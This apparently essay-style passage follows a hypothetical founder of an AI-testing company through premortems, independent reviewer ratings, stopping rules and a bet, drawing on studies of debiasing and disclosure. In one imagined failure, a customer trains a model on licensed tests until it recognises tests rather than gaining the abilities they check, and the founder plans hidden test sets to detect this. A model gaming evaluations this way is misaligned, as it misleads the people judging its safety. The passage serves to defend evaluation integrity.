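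The technique doesn't always have a large effect. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a high starting score for a supplier put their chance of using it again at 74%, compared with 68% for those who also considered the opposite. The two groups' ratings of its service didn't differ reliably. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* reports that considering an alternative didn't reduce bias when people found it implausible. The founder should therefore get the opposing argument from somebody who believes it, because a version she invents herself may be weak and easy to dismiss.

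She also does a premortem, in which people imagine that a plan has already failed and write down why. Its supporters often cite an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in which people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Gary Klein, who popularised the premortem, described this in 2007 as a 30% improvement in the ability to identify reasons correctly. But Mitchell, Russo and Pennington didn't assess the quality of the reasons, as Collins points out in *The premortem*, so the extra ones may all have been bad.

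Collins also describes a more relevant test by Gallop and Bischoff (2016). They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to small teams and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. A panel judged the results. Teams that did a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams were also better at spotting the severe problems that the people on the original project had missed.

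However, *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) found that premortems lowered people's confidence but also led them to blame more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. Premortems did not make them more likely to do anything to improve their results. The four studies included 2,345 people, who did things like predicting basketball results or setting themselves health goals.

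The founder writes two accounts dated three years ahead, and in each she records which of her own decisions led to the failure. In the first, the company has gone bankrupt. In the second, it is thriving but has made AI more dangerous. The second account is more useful because she would notice a bankruptcy anyway. In it, she writes that her biggest customer used the licence to train a model until it passed every test, but the model had only learned to recognise tests. She records that she sold the licence because she needed the money.

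### Ratings from people who haven't seen hers

She sends five reviewers a description of both products and her causal chain, without the numbers. She picks two of the reviewers, a donor with no stake in the company picks two more, and a known critic of safety startups picks the last. Each reviewer works alone and writes down a total and the main reason for it before seeing anyone else's.

Telling reviewers to ignore the founder's number would not be enough. In a dissertation on conflicts of interest, Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States. They first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some were also warned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted their answers to be too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

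Evidence from the Canadian programme suggests that outside reviewers can predict the results of inventions, but nobody has tested whether they can predict net impact. The ratings are therefore most useful for finding out what the founder has missed.

The reviewers give −4, 0, +1, +2 and +6, for a mean of +1. Including the founder's +10 with equal weight more than doubles the mean, to +2.5, and she has more at stake than any of the reviewers.

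### Why the −4 matters more than the average

The five ratings average +1, but their standard deviation is 3.6. Even if the reviewers' errors are independent and unbiased, the mean could easily be off by 1.6, which leaves a 27% chance that the company does harm. The founder would have much less to worry about if all five reviewers had said +1.

Averaging also treats the −4 as an error, when the reviewer who gave it may know something the others don't. To find out, the founder asks everyone to rate the two products separately.

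| Reviewer | Audits | Licence | Total | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic's choice | +1 | −5 | −4 | Developers will train models on the tests they generate |
| Former tester at an AI developer | 0 | 0 | 0 | Developers already run similar tests |
| Security consultant | +1 | 0 | +1 | Customers will fix only the cheap faults |
| University researcher | +1 | +1 | +2 | Other testers could use the published methods |
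| The founder's former colleague | +3 | +3 | +6 | The team is unusually good |
| Mean | +1.2 | −0.2 | +1.0 | |

None of the reviewers thinks the audits would do harm. Almost all their disagreement is about the licence, and the reviewer who gave it the lowest rating cites a harm that the founder had already listed as possible. The reviewer chosen by the critic has seen a developer use another company's tests in this way, and three of the other reviewers say they hadn't considered it.

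The other four value the licence at +1 on average. If there is a one in four chance that the dissenter is right about the −5, the licence is worth −0.5 (0.25 × −5 + 0.75 × 1). Selling it would make sense only if the founder were more than 83% sure that the dissenter is wrong. She can also add the licence later, but she can't undo the training once a developer has trained on the tests. So she starts with a small pilot that offers only audits.

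This doesn't mean any one reviewer should have a veto. If the −4 had come from a general distrust of startups, the founder couldn't have checked it or changed her plan to address it. If the reviewer had instead worried that clean reports speed up releases, dropping the licence wouldn't have helped, because the audits would still produce those reports. She would have had to stop customers from quoting them, or not start the company.

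### Stopping rules, a review date and a bet

Before she signs a contract, the founder writes down the terms of the pilot:

- It will run for nine months with two developers, and the review date is 30 September 2027.
- Before testing begins, each developer will list the faults it already knows about.
- The company will continue only if the tests find at least five serious faults missing from those lists and the developers fix at least three of them.
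- The pilot will end early if a developer brings a release forward because of a clean report, or trains a model on the tests.
- The critic's choice and the security consultant will decide whether any of this has happened.

To detect whether a developer has trained a model on her tests, she keeps a fifth of them secret. If the model fails 30% of the secret tests but only 5% of similar tests that the developer has seen, the developer has probably used the tests it saw for training.

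The startup trials and the two charities offer only indirect support for rules like these. The founder has at least avoided the mistake made in Ghana, where the target didn't specify which survey would count. Her thresholds are still guesses, and a useful company could miss them within nine months through bad luck.

She also offers the critic a bet, as Habryka did with Kidd, but chooses a question that a third party can check by the review date. The bet is on whether either developer will delay a release because of an audit. The founder puts the chance at 70% and the critic at 20%. If she stakes $450 against the critic's $550, each expects to gain $250.

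The bet probably won't make her estimate more accurate. The evidence that financial incentives reduce bias is weak, according to *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* Incentives seem to help when people know how to get the right answer but don't make the effort, and the founder is already making an effort. The bet is more useful as a record of what each side expected. Also, if she refuses terms that would favour her at 70%, she probably doesn't believe the 70%.

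### How the procedure can fail

Friendly reviewers are the simplest problem. If the founder replaces the reviewer chosen by the critic with another former colleague, who gives a +6, the mean score rises from +1 to +3, and nobody explains what is wrong with the licence.

A procedure that looks careful can also make people more confident than the evidence justifies. The team planning Edinburgh's tram line claimed to be more than 95% certain of staying within budget, although Flyvbjerg and Budzier say that data available at the time indicated a 20% risk of exceeding it. The tram cost 52% more than planned, after adjusting for inflation. One overrun can't prove which probability was right, but Flyvbjerg and Budzier think the project's quantitative risk analysis seems to have made the optimism worse.

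The founder could use her review as a badge in the same way. She might put "independently reviewed" on her website and start selling the licence a year later, and customers would assume the reviewers had approved it. She can make this harder by publishing all five ratings and the reasons for them, including the −4, and stating which products they cover.

Disclosing interests doesn't solve the problem of friendly reviewers. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had some students look at jars of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and estimate their value, with suggestions from advisers who had examined the jars closely. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

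| How the experimenters paid advisers | Average suggestion | Average error of the final estimates |
|---|---|---|
| For accurate estimates, which they disclosed | $16.48 | $5.25 |
| For high estimates, which they didn't disclose | $20.16 | $5.14 |
| For high estimates, which they disclosed | $24.16 | $6.69 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. They may have expected the students to discount their advice, or felt freer to mislead people who had been warned. The students didn't discount the advice enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so their estimates became less accurate. A direct replication has since reproduced the effect on advisers, but the effect on the people they advise is less certain.

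Disclosure doesn't always backfire. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that it can reduce bias when advisers think they are expected to put clients first. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, randomly chose which of 838 reviewers at a medical journal would see the authors' declared interests. The declarations made no difference to how the reviewers rated the papers' quality.

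Even if the founder's former colleague has disclosed their friendship, readers may still give his rating too much weight. Replacing him with someone who has no connection to her would work better than disclosure. If she can't find anyone else who understands the tests, she can keep his reasons but leave his rating out of the average, which would then fall from +1 to −0.25.

The review also takes time. If it delays the company by six weeks, and the audits' benefits are spread evenly over three years, the delay reduces their value by about 4%, or 0.05 points. That is a small loss to accept to avoid a product that might do 5 points of harm. But the benefits may not be spread evenly. If a developer is choosing its outside testers next week for the most dangerous model of the year, a founder who waits six weeks could lose most of the good she might have done.

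In that case she could get two outside ratings in two days, sign a contract for a single audit, and do the full review later, before she sells the licence or takes investors' money. But she may always feel too busy for the full review, especially in a field that changes this fast, so she could write its date into the first contract and give the customer the right to cancel if she misses it.
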